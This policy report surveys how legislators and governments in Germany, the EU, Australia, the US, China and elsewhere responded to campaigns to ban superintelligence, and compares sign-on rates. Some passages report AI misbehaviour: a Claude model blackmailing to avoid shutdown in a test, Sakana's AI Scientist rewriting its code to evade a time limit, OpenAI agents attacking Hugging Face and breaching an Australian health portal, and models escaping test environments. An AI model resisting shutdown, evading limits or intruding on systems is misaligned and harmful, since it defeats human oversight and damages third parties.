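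Four AI experts publicly supported the statement: Hinton, Krueger, Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Russell had insisted that the October 2025 letter was not a ban in the usual sense, but this statement plainly calls for a prohibition. He compared the race to superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole human race. Krueger wrote that he wanted effective regulation but that no developer could comply with it at present, because developers do not understand what they are building. If he is right, the choice between strict regulation and a ban, which sharply divided American voters in polls, makes no practical difference for now.

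The best-known critic of extinction warnings in Canadian industry is Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere. He did not address ControlAI's statement, but in September, on a panel with Solomon in Montreal, he objected to people who "throw out numbers" such as a 10% chance of extinction. He called such figures a "gut vibe check" presented as though somebody had measured it. He also distrusted Dario Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules, which he saw as a few Silicon Valley companies trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He wanted rules based on the technology as it exists and on foreseeable near-term developments.

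Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere develops its own language models, but he is right that nobody has calculated the odds. But the Canadian statement does not depend on any percentage, and a risk nobody can measure may still be large. His complaint about pulling up the ladder applies to licences and safety standards, which established companies can afford more easily than new ones. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict the leading companies first.

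## How have legislators in continental Europe, Australia and New Zealand responded?

By April 2026 ControlAI had one named supporter in the German parliament. Most other continental lawmakers who have signed an appeal about advanced AI signed a broader call for international "red lines", which commits them to less than a ban on superintelligence. The German government sees the European Union's AI Act as the solution, and other European politicians may well agree. In Australia and New Zealand, campaigners have mostly asked for ordinary regulation.

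### One German supporter

On 27 April 2026, the latest count on record, ControlAI listed one supporter of its German campaign statement, Matthias David Mieves, though the number may have grown since. Mieves is a Social Democrat (SPD) who has represented Kaiserslautern in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, since 2021. He previously spent ten years at Deutsche Telekom, according to Initiative Jugendparlament's *Matthias Mieves, MdB*. The SPD governs in coalition with the Christian Democrats (CDU), so his demand was directed at a government that includes his own party.

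The statement on the website was unfinished. In it, ControlAI called protecting Germans from superintelligence a national security priority, but asked Canada to negotiate the international ban. It also invited any "member of the House of Lords" to sign, and mentioned a draft bill it had presented to the British prime minister's office. Its staff had evidently combined the Canadian text with the British sign-up form and changed one word. ControlAI did not launch the Canadian campaign until 3 June, so the German page was probably a draft that went online early.

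Exactly what Mieves agreed to is therefore unclear. He presumably saw a version that addressed its demand to Germany, since a Bundestag member has no reason to lobby the Canadian government. One name on a draft is also weak evidence of how the other 629 members would respond if ControlAI asked them all.

osna.fm's *SPD Demands Trillion-Euro Private Capital to Build Europe's AI Safety and Economic* reported that Mieves and his SPD colleague Johannes Schätzl wanted Europe to raise a trillion euros of private money for AI, so that it could compete with the United States and China. This is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but a trillion euros would pay for some very capable models, and Mieves would have to decide at what point the investment should stop.

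### What the lobby register shows

Since 2022 Germany has required professional lobbyists to join a public register and describe in it the policies they want to influence. ControlAI's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* ("safe AI development", 2026) is dated 19 January and filed under the name of its American company, Control AI US Inc. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) followed on 28 January. The two groups' registration numbers are 18 apart, so they probably joined within days of each other.

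ControlAI's stated aim was to minimise the risks of powerful AI by building up safety standards and oversight for advanced systems, and it did not mention a ban. The group replaced this text after about eight and a half hours, and the new version may have been stronger. If it was not, ControlAI started in Germany as it had in Britain, by asking for regulation first. By October it was openly arguing in the German media for a ban on developing superintelligence, a demand covered in heise online's *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026).

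PauseAI Germany, despite its name, went further. It called for a ban on superintelligence under international law, which governments would lift only on the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) statement of October 2025. It also made four more specific demands:

- an international AI safety authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve training runs and assess safety;
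- technical thresholds above which developers need approval;
- independent safety tests before release;
- international methods of verification.

PauseAI Germany wanted the government to press for the agreement in the EU and the United Nations, rather than pass a German law. This was realistic because EU law already covers AI models, which leaves Germany little power to regulate them by itself.

The register is much less useful for checking how many lawmakers the campaigners have met, because lobbyists in Germany, unlike those in Canada, need not report individual meetings. Members' replies to voters may eventually reveal more. A volunteer website, *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, helps people post questions on Abgeordnetenwatch, which publishes the questions and politicians' answers. The volunteer site also links to ControlAI's tool for sending a ready-made message. The volunteers'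 own suggestions for phone calls are mild, such as asking a member to support a national AI risk strategy or more resources for oversight.

PauseAI has had more success with German academics than ControlAI has had with the Bundestag. *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an opinion piece in the Berliner Zeitung, reported that more than 150 German professors had backed PauseAI's appeal for red lines and binding safety standards at the 2026 AI summit. Campaigners also face public scepticism in Germany. Fersen (2026) argued in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* that much of the public takes talk of superintelligence for a Silicon Valley sales pitch, and quoted a 2023 commentary that called AI hype the best marketing technology companies could wish for.

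Fersen thought this was a mistake, because companies sell superintelligence as a product while the people warning about it want to stop those companies. He offered no polling for his claim about the public, and Politico's September survey fits it only loosely, since support for pausing AI was lowest in Germany but not much higher in the other five countries.

### The AfD's question about a moratorium

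The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, raised the loss of control in the Bundestag six months before ControlAI's entry in the register. Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht*, put 30 written questions to the government on 9 July. They asked, among other things, whether it was considering:

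- a moratorium on AI with the potential to modify itself, until comprehensive legal and ethical rules existed;
- a special approval requirement for systems that develop human-like decision-making or autonomy;
- compulsory "sandboxing", which means running experimental systems in isolation.

The AfD members based their concern on two cases. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private life to avoid being shut down, which they said happened in 84% of the scenarios. Anthropic had built the test to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often it would blackmail anyone in normal use. In the second, the AI Scientist, a research program from the Japanese company Sakana AI, changed its own code to get around a time limit and restarted itself.

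The Sakana program edited the software that ran it, not the language model. Any AI that writes and runs code could do something similar, so a moratorium on "potential for self-modification" might have stopped ordinary programming assistants. A ban on superintelligence would be narrower. The AfD's proposal was closer to a pause that would have ended once lawmakers had written the rules, whether or not scientists had learned to control such systems.

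The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) replied on 21 July. It answered the question about a moratorium together with three others and did not say whether it had considered a moratorium. It pointed to the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models would begin to apply on 2 August, and said it planned no additional national rules for AI models. It said it had no further information about the Claude tests.

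In other answers, the government said that most of the AI projects it funds count as research and development, which the Act largely exempts. It had not yet decided how much to spend on AI safety research in 2025 and 2026. It reported spending about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and responsible AI, plus €50 million a year for five university AI centres that do some of this work.

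The AfD members were partly wrong when they wrote that systems able to rewrite their own code would typically be high-risk or even prohibited under Article 5 of the Act. Article 5 bans particular uses, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, none of which concerns self-modification. A developer could build such a system in the EU without breaking that article.

The party has not campaigned for restrictions since. In March 2026, *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern* (Jünger, Höchst and colleagues, 2026) proposed a German-led "AI Airbus", a European project to build powerful language models and computing capacity, and called for radically shorter approval times for AI projects. Eight months earlier, Jünger and several other signatories had asked about an approval requirement for human-like AI. Such a requirement is compatible with faster approvals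 if it covers only a few extreme systems, but the members did not explain how they would distinguish those systems from the rest.

The AfD would be an awkward ally for campaigners even if it were more consistent, because the other parties refuse to work with it. ControlAI's British and Canadian lists depend on politicians from rival parties being willing to appear together.

### The Bundestag after the summer of 2026

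The other parties spoke up after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 16 September, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach of the SPD, who chairs the research committee and is a former health minister, did not think self-regulation would be enough. He feared that AI could soon develop harmful substances or attack financial markets.

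That month Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the Greens in the Bundestag, went much further. In a guest article with Jörn Pohl, the head of his office, he wrote that politicians could hardly avoid declaring "a moratorium for new AI applications", and that humanity's survival must not depend on a handful of "tech oligarchs" (*Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*). They also wanted international minimum rules and a body to monitor compliance, and thought only the UN could coordinate this.

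Taken literally, a moratorium on new AI applications would stop a hospital from introducing an AI scheduling program, but companies could keep training more powerful models as long as they didn't release them. It would be much broader than a ban on superintelligence and could still fail to prevent superintelligence. Von Notz probably meant the most advanced systems, but a law would have to specify which ones.

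The Bundestag debated controlling AI on 25 September at the Greens' request. According to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), Lauterbach called for slower development of new models rather than a ban, because he expected AI to be doing most AI development within two years. He also wanted Germany to catch up in AI to avoid a "brutal dependence" on others. The two aims are compatible if the leading companies slow down and Europeans do not, but those companies are unlikely to accept that.

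The Greens' co-leader, Franziska Brantner, cited the models that had broken out of their test environments and wanted supervisors who could deal with the companies as equals. Thomas Jarzombek, a CDU junior minister, wanted global safety standards but more emphasis on making it easier to found AI companies. Sonja Lemke of the Left Party talked about paying authors whose work companies use for training. The AfD's Tobias Ebenberger, who had signed both of his party's texts, made the sharpest remark on superintelligence, saying that nobody could want one that had made itself independent. The remark does not call for a law against superintelligence, and someone who expects to control one could agree with it.

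The Greens then wrote a motion calling for stricter safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026), a notice of 29 October. Members first debated the motion on 13 November and sent it to committee. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) summarises it more fully. The Greens wanted binding requirements for AI that develops itself or other AI, checks on how to interrupt and safely shut down such systems in an emergency, and personal accountability for executives. They also wanted to turn Germany's new AI safety institute, which the government was still setting up, into an independent testing body. The summary mentions neither a ban nor von Notz's moratorium.

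These proposals resemble the kill-switch bill in the US Congress more than the Sanders–Casar ban. The change between September and November may reflect what the whole party could accept. Opposition motions have little chance of passing, so the Greens lost nothing practical by leaving out the moratorium. They may have expected a moderate text to put more pressure on the SPD, whose research chairman had asked for slower development.

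### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU. Every developer of a general-purpose model must meet transparency and copyright rules. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have. PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal used the same number as a limit, but the Act allows companies to exceed it if they follow the stricter rules.

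Those duties are to test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's introductory text mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that follow it must always examine four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

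Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also promise to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and not to go ahead if a model exceeds that level. This is the closest thing in EU rules to FLI's conditional prohibition, but each company sets its own limit, and the code does not require scientific consensus or public consent. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

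A lawmaker could reasonably conclude from all this that the EU has dealt with loss of control. National lawmakers also have another reason to leave the subject alone, because the Act harmonises rules across the EU and a national ban on certain models might conflict with it. A Bundestag member who wants a prohibition can ask the government to negotiate one, as PauseAI Germany suggests, but cannot easily introduce a bill like Alex Sobel's in Britain.

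The Act is still a poor substitute for the ban campaigners want, because it does not forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. A company could lawfully try if it judged the risks acceptable and the AI Office did not intervene. The definition of a general-purpose model, which the Bundesregierung quoted in full, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototypes before release to the market. The Commission expects companies to manage risks from the start of training if they intend to sell the model. A company that kept a dangerous system for its own research would have a better argument that the rules did not apply, although it could lose control of that system just as easily. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

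### Members of the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were discussing very powerful AI earlier than most national legislators. In April 2023, weeks after FLI's pause letter, a dozen MEPs working on the AI Act published their own open letter, including Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were steering the law through Parliament. They found some of FLI's claims alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They did not support a pause, but promised rules for such models in the Act and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, and US President Joe Biden to call a world summit on the subject.

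Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, took a similar view that June, just after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. He said doomsday scenarios would not scare MEPs off, though they agreed that lawmakers had to intervene, according to Kieler Nachrichten's *Digitalpolitik im Wettlauf mit KI*. He worried that companies would develop AI elsewhere if the EU regulated it too strictly. Reinhard Brandl, the digital policy spokesman for the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies in the Bundestag, feared that Europeans would then have to buy systems built to American and Chinese standards.

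By September 2025 Lagodinsky and Benifei had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its organisers wanted governments to agree on the red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call does not specify a final list, but possible red lines include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. A signatory might therefore want to outlaw superintelligence, or only to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

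The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's AI working group with Benifei, and Jan Riise, a Green member of the Swedish parliament. The table lists these lawmakers alongside supporters of texts that do call for a prohibition.

| Lawmaker | Legislature | Text | Calls for a ban on superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
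| Matthias Mieves | Bundestag | ControlAI's German statement | Yes, by international agreement |
| Three MEPs, not named in press reports | European Parliament | FLI's October 2025 statement | Yes, until its two conditions are met |
| Brando Benifei (Italy) | European Parliament | Red-lines call | No, the red lines are left to governments |
| Sergey Lagodinsky (Germany) | European Parliament | Red-lines call | No |
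| Michael McNamara (Ireland) | European Parliament | Red-lines call | No |
| Jan Riise | Swedish parliament | Red-lines call | No |

The three unnamed MEPs may be among the people listed below them, so nobody should add up the rows.

Campaigners for a ban evidently saw the red-lines call as useful. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthony Aguirre of FLI signed it, as did Connor Leahy, as chief executive of Conjecture. So did Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill a year later. They probably saw the call as a first step towards something stricter, but it is much less clear that the MEPs did.

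The list also includes people who helped write Europe's existing rules, such as Matthias Samwald, a co-chair of the EU's code of practice; Marta Ziosi, one of its vice-chairs; and Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the AI Act. They presumably know those rules as well as anybody, and they still wanted an international agreement, which weakens the idea that the Act has settled the matter. A signatory could be satisfied with the EU's rules and still want the United States and China to accept something similar, but loss of control in another country would affect Europeans too.

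### Australia and New Zealand

Australian legislators had considered a law on AI well before the incidents of 2026. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended legislation for high-risk uses of AI, which it said should include general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Before the federal election of May 2025, the campaign Australians for AI Safety asked parties and candidates to support a national AI safety institute and binding rules for the most dangerous systems. Neither pledge committed a candidate to a ban on superintelligence, so the campaign's requests were closer to ControlAI's British statement, which asked only for regulation, than to its Canadian one.

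In New Zealand, a group of academics and AI specialists made a similar request in 2025. They wrote to the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the opposition leader, Chris Hipkins, asking them to cooperate on AI regulation that would survive a change of government. The group's main concerns were present harms and public trust.

In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government statistics portal connected with the health system. dpa-AFX reported the incident alongside the Bundestag debate and quoted the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, calling it "very worrying". A statistics portal normally holds totals rather than patients' records, so the direct harm may have been small. But it was a public system in a country that had no part in building the agent, and no Australian law on the use of AI would have given regulators there a say in how OpenAI tested it.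 To prevent a repetition, Australian legislators would need influence over AI development in the United States, which is the argument campaigners make for an international agreement.

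## How have governments answered calls for a prohibition?

No government appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence by early December 2026. President Trump called the fear behind calls for a ban a hoax, although he later promised "joint guardrails" with China. Canada, Germany and the European Commission agree that the most advanced AI poses serious risks, but they want testing, common standards and perhaps an international institution to verify compliance.

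### Trump's rejection

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump dismissed the campaigners' central claim in a series of posts. He called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared it to the investigation of his first campaign's ties to Russia. According to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*, he thought the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that it already had one.

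He did give one argument, in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". But this counts against his case, because people who ask for rules that would ruin them probably mean what they say. Two days later, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, suggested a more plausible motive. CityNews reported him as saying that the companies "at the top of the class" wanted everyone behind them to slow down so that they could stay in first place. His suspicion is reasonable when companies call for a slowdown, but the heads of the leading companies have not asked for a ban on superintelligence, so their motives tell us little about the case for one.

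Trump rejected international control of AI on 22 September, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News quoted him. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call. His officials have adopted the term, so an American document about "super intelligence" may refer to AI in general. Campaigners will also find it harder to put their demand to him, because in his usage a ban on superintelligence would mean a ban on AI.

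Trump's position on milder rules is less fixed. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported the day before the "hoax" posts that he was not against some guardrails. He said the same in a CBS interview reported on 9 November, as long as the rules did not leave American companies far behind Chinese ones, which he claimed faced no such limits (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). That claim was wrong, because China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security since 2023. But China has no known legal limit on how capable a model can be, which is the kind of rule campaigners want.

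### The White House Accord

The US administration's remedy is self-regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 September that the company's managers, rather than a group of AI agents, were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. If he is right, companies need better management, not restrictions on what they build. Eight days later, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls.

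Officials met the companies on 3 December and announced some deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day the companies will announce how they plan to introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".
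- By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

These promises are a sensible response to the summer's incidents. But the auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, and the standards are internal. The companies also accepted no limit on how capable their systems can be, so a company could meet every deadline while working towards superintelligence.

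### Canada, Germany and the European Commission

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, avoided a direct answer when asked at a conference in Montreal on 16 September whether AI poses an existential risk, saying, "We take all the risks seriously." He added that such warnings were not new and that Canada had already acted, citing $50 million for its AI Safety Institute. He did call the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing".

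On the same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, the non-profit through which Yoshua Bengio is trying to develop a new form of AI that is trustworthy from the start. Canada's share is $150 million, according to Karadeglija. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2025 statement. Both governments are funding research that might one day help meet the statement's first condition for lifting a prohibition, scientific consensus on safety, but they have not adopted the prohibition itself.

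The investment also has an industrial purpose. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the Montreal conference that his country's alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. A government with that aim has reason to dislike rules that would stop its own companies from catching up, although a ban only on superintelligence would hardly affect them for now.

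Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, after the banking crisis, to coordinate national regulators and recommend standards. The Financial Stability Board cannot force governments to adopt its recommendations. A similar board for AI could help countries agree on how to test models, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing a ban, which would need inspectors and penalties. The United States and China both belong to the financial board, and an AI board without them would have little influence over the leading companies. Asked a week later whether Canada was taking a leading role in international efforts, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots.

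The European Commission has come closest to endorsing Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI development. In a speech on 16 September, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning. She said she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts "to pace the frontier". The Commission can already fine companies under the AI Act, which gives it more power over them than Carney's board would have, but von der Leyen offered to help with a voluntary slowdown.

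### The call at the United Nations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN on 21 September. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed it, as did Carney, Anthony Albanese of Australia, and the leaders of Singapore, Spain, South Africa and others. Karadeglija counted 20 countries, while Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders. Part of the difference is that von der Leyen signed for the EU, and the statement was still open to new signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when it launched.

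The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

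Three days after the launch, Albanese disclosed details of a breach that illustrates why governments need incident reports. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian health portal in June and opened "both public and non-public files". OpenAI had told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and formed a task force to review how the government responds to such incidents, Global News reported.

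The statement differs from a prohibition mainly in what would happen if a company built a system above a threshold. A ban would make this illegal, whereas the leaders propose that governments meet to discuss the system, which by then would already exist. The leaders want testing before deployment, which, like the approval in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, could come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. Inspectors would check whether companies followed safety standards, whereas under the treaty that Canadian campaigners want, they would check that nobody was building a superintelligence.

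The statement also does not bind the governments that signed it. They did not define the thresholds, and asked others only to "explore" the institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they did not call outright for a slowdown, let alone a ban. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the statement because he wanted to use AI effectively while guarding against risks that cross borders.

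Still, campaigners have some reason to welcome it. An institution that could inspect data centres and measure what models can do would help enforce a ban. Governments could later agree that developers must stop at a threshold until states had met, which would resemble FLI's conditional prohibition. That would take a further political decision, and the governments with the most influence over AI companies have not agreed even to the first step.

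The UN's scientists gave governments little reason to go further. In a report published the same day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that agents might learn to recognise their developers' safety limits and find ways around them, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools agents can use, monitoring, and a way to cut off a system that behaves dangerously.

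### China and its dialogue with the United States

China's public position is that AI must stay under human control and that countries should cooperate to prevent security risks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that President Xi Jinping told Trump this in Shenzhen on 19 November. A government with this position could support a ban on uncontrollable AI or try to build a superintelligence that obeys it.

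In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, NDTV reported. He named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model because of their hacking capabilities. A similar fear of misuse led members of the US Congress to write to the White House about Mythos in May.

Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials discussed AI on 20 September, while Trump was publicly rejecting regulation. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced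 models before release. He called the channel a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

The channel will be difficult to run. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely example would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

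In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding about military AI. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific military limits. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden in November 2024, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would verify the other's compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

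The understanding covers only the use of AI in war, so even if both armies comply, it would not prevent a company from building a superintelligence. A rule that a person must approve an attack is also of little help against a system that no longer takes orders.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying of superintelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. His remarks were still a notable change, since he had called the danger a hoax in September. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

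The United States has kept trying to stay ahead in AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants to use control over chips to enforce a ban on superintelligence. Bessent instead wants to use it to preserve the American lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

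### How close has any government come?

The table lists the main statements by date and what each would restrict in practice.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Position | What it would restrict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | United States | AI takeover is a hoax | Nothing | NDTV |
| 16 September | Canada | Takes "all the risks seriously" and funds safer AI | Nothing | CityNews |
| 16 September | France | Slowing down would protect the American leaders | Nothing | CityNews |
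| 16 September | European Commission | Will support companies that pace themselves | The speed of development, if companies agree | CityNews |
| 21 September | 20 countries and the Commission | Test models, agree on standards, explore an institution | The release of untested models | Hindustan Times |
| 22 September | United States | Rejects international control of AI | Nothing | Global News |
| 19 November | China | AI must remain under human control | Nothing specific | Rediff |
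| 20 November | United States | Will agree on "joint guardrails" with China | Not yet decided | KJZZ |
| 3 December | United States | Companies should set and audit their own standards | Whatever the companies' standards forbid | CNA |

Britain belongs with the governments that have declined, since its ministers said that Alex Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

The evidence that no government has endorsed a ban is mostly the absence of reports of an endorsement. Campaigners would almost certainly publicise one, since it would be their greatest success so far. The press covered the UN statement widely without reporting that any of its signatories wanted a prohibition. But a leader can sign a compromise while privately favouring something stricter, and a minister in a small country could have supported a ban in a speech that the international press ignored.

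## How do sign-on rates compare between legislatures?

About 7% of British and Canadian parliamentarians have signed a ControlAI statement or belong to a party that endorsed one. In the German Bundestag, the US Congress and the European Parliament, fewer than 1% of members are known to have signed a call to ban superintelligence. The British statement doesn't mention a ban, and two-thirds of the Canadian total comes from one party's endorsement.

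A sign-on rate is the number of lawmakers who signed, divided by either the number of members in the legislature or the number campaigners briefed. The table gives both rates where the numbers exist.

| Legislature | Members | Briefed by ControlAI | Signatories | Months of campaigning | Date of count | Share of members | Share of those briefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | about 1,400 | no separate figure | 93 | 16 | 5 May 2026 | 6.6% | unknown |
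| UK Parliament and devolved legislatures | about 1,700 | about 160 | 125 | 16 | 5 May 2026 | 7.4% | 78% |
| Canadian Parliament | 448 | about 120 | 33 | 9 | 3 June 2026 | 7.4% | 28% |
| Bundestag | 630 | no separate figure | 1 | 3 | 27 April 2026 | 0.2% | unknown |
| US Congress | 535 | 18 | 3 sponsors of the ban bill | 15 | 24 September 2026 | 0.6% | not meaningful |
| European Parliament | 720 | none reported | 3, on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) open letter | no ControlAI campaign | 22 October 2025 | 0.4% | unknown |

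### Share of members

The British figures come from lgonza, who counted 125 signatories and put them at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400 (125 ÷ 0.089), roughly the 650 MPs plus 750 members of the House of Lords. But 32 of the 125 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which had 279 seats in total at the time. lgonza seems to have counted these 32 as signatories but left the rest of those legislatures' members out of the total.

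At Westminster, 93 of 1,400 members signed the statement, or 6.6%. That total assumes 750 peers, but the Lords has no fixed size, and with 850 peers the rate would be 6.2%. In the devolved legislatures, 32 of 279 members signed, or 11.5%, although they cannot pass the national regulation that the statement calls for. The combined rate is 7.4% (125 of 1,679). Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of the 32 may no longer be in office.

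In Canada, 33 of 448 lawmakers (343 MPs and 105 senators) are counted as signatories, or 7.4%. They include the 21 MPs of the Bloc Québécois, because one colleague signed for all of them. Counting the Bloc as a single signature lowers the rate to 2.9% (13 of 448), and excluding the Bloc entirely gives 2.8% (12 of 427). Canadian lawmakers who decided individually were less than half as likely to sign as British ones.

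### Share of those briefed

ControlAI says it wins over about half of the British lawmakers it briefs. According to lgonza, the more exact figure is 48.5%, which covers only politicians who did not already support the cause and excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings were with such politicians, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, so at least 47 of the 125 signatories probably signed without needing a briefing.

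The Canadian rate of 28% (33 ÷ 120) does not exclude such people, so the comparable British rate is the cruder 78% (125 ÷ 160). Counting the Bloc's 21 MPs as one signatory reduces the Canadian rate to 11% (13 ÷ 120). That may be slightly unfair to the Canadian campaign, because the total still includes any Bloc MPs who were briefed. But even if all 21 had met ControlAI, the rate for everybody else would be only 12% (12 ÷ 99).

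Timing also lowers the Canadian rate, which was counted on the day the statement launched, whereas British lawmakers had 16 months to sign. Three more senators signed in the next 16 days, raising the rate to 30% if the whole Bloc is counted and 13% if the Bloc is counted as one signature.

ControlAI has not published a separate number of briefings for Germany, but in March it reported having briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany together. At the average Canadian pace of about 13 a month, perhaps 80 of them were Canadian, which would leave around 20 Germans. With one German signature, that gives a rough sign-on rate of 5%, which a second signature would double.

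ControlAI has not claimed to have briefed any of the three known sponsors of the US ban bill, so its briefing figures don't give a useful sign-on rate for the United States. The three sponsors would be 17% of the 18 members briefed in person, but under 3% of the more than 100 members and staff in ControlAI's combined total.

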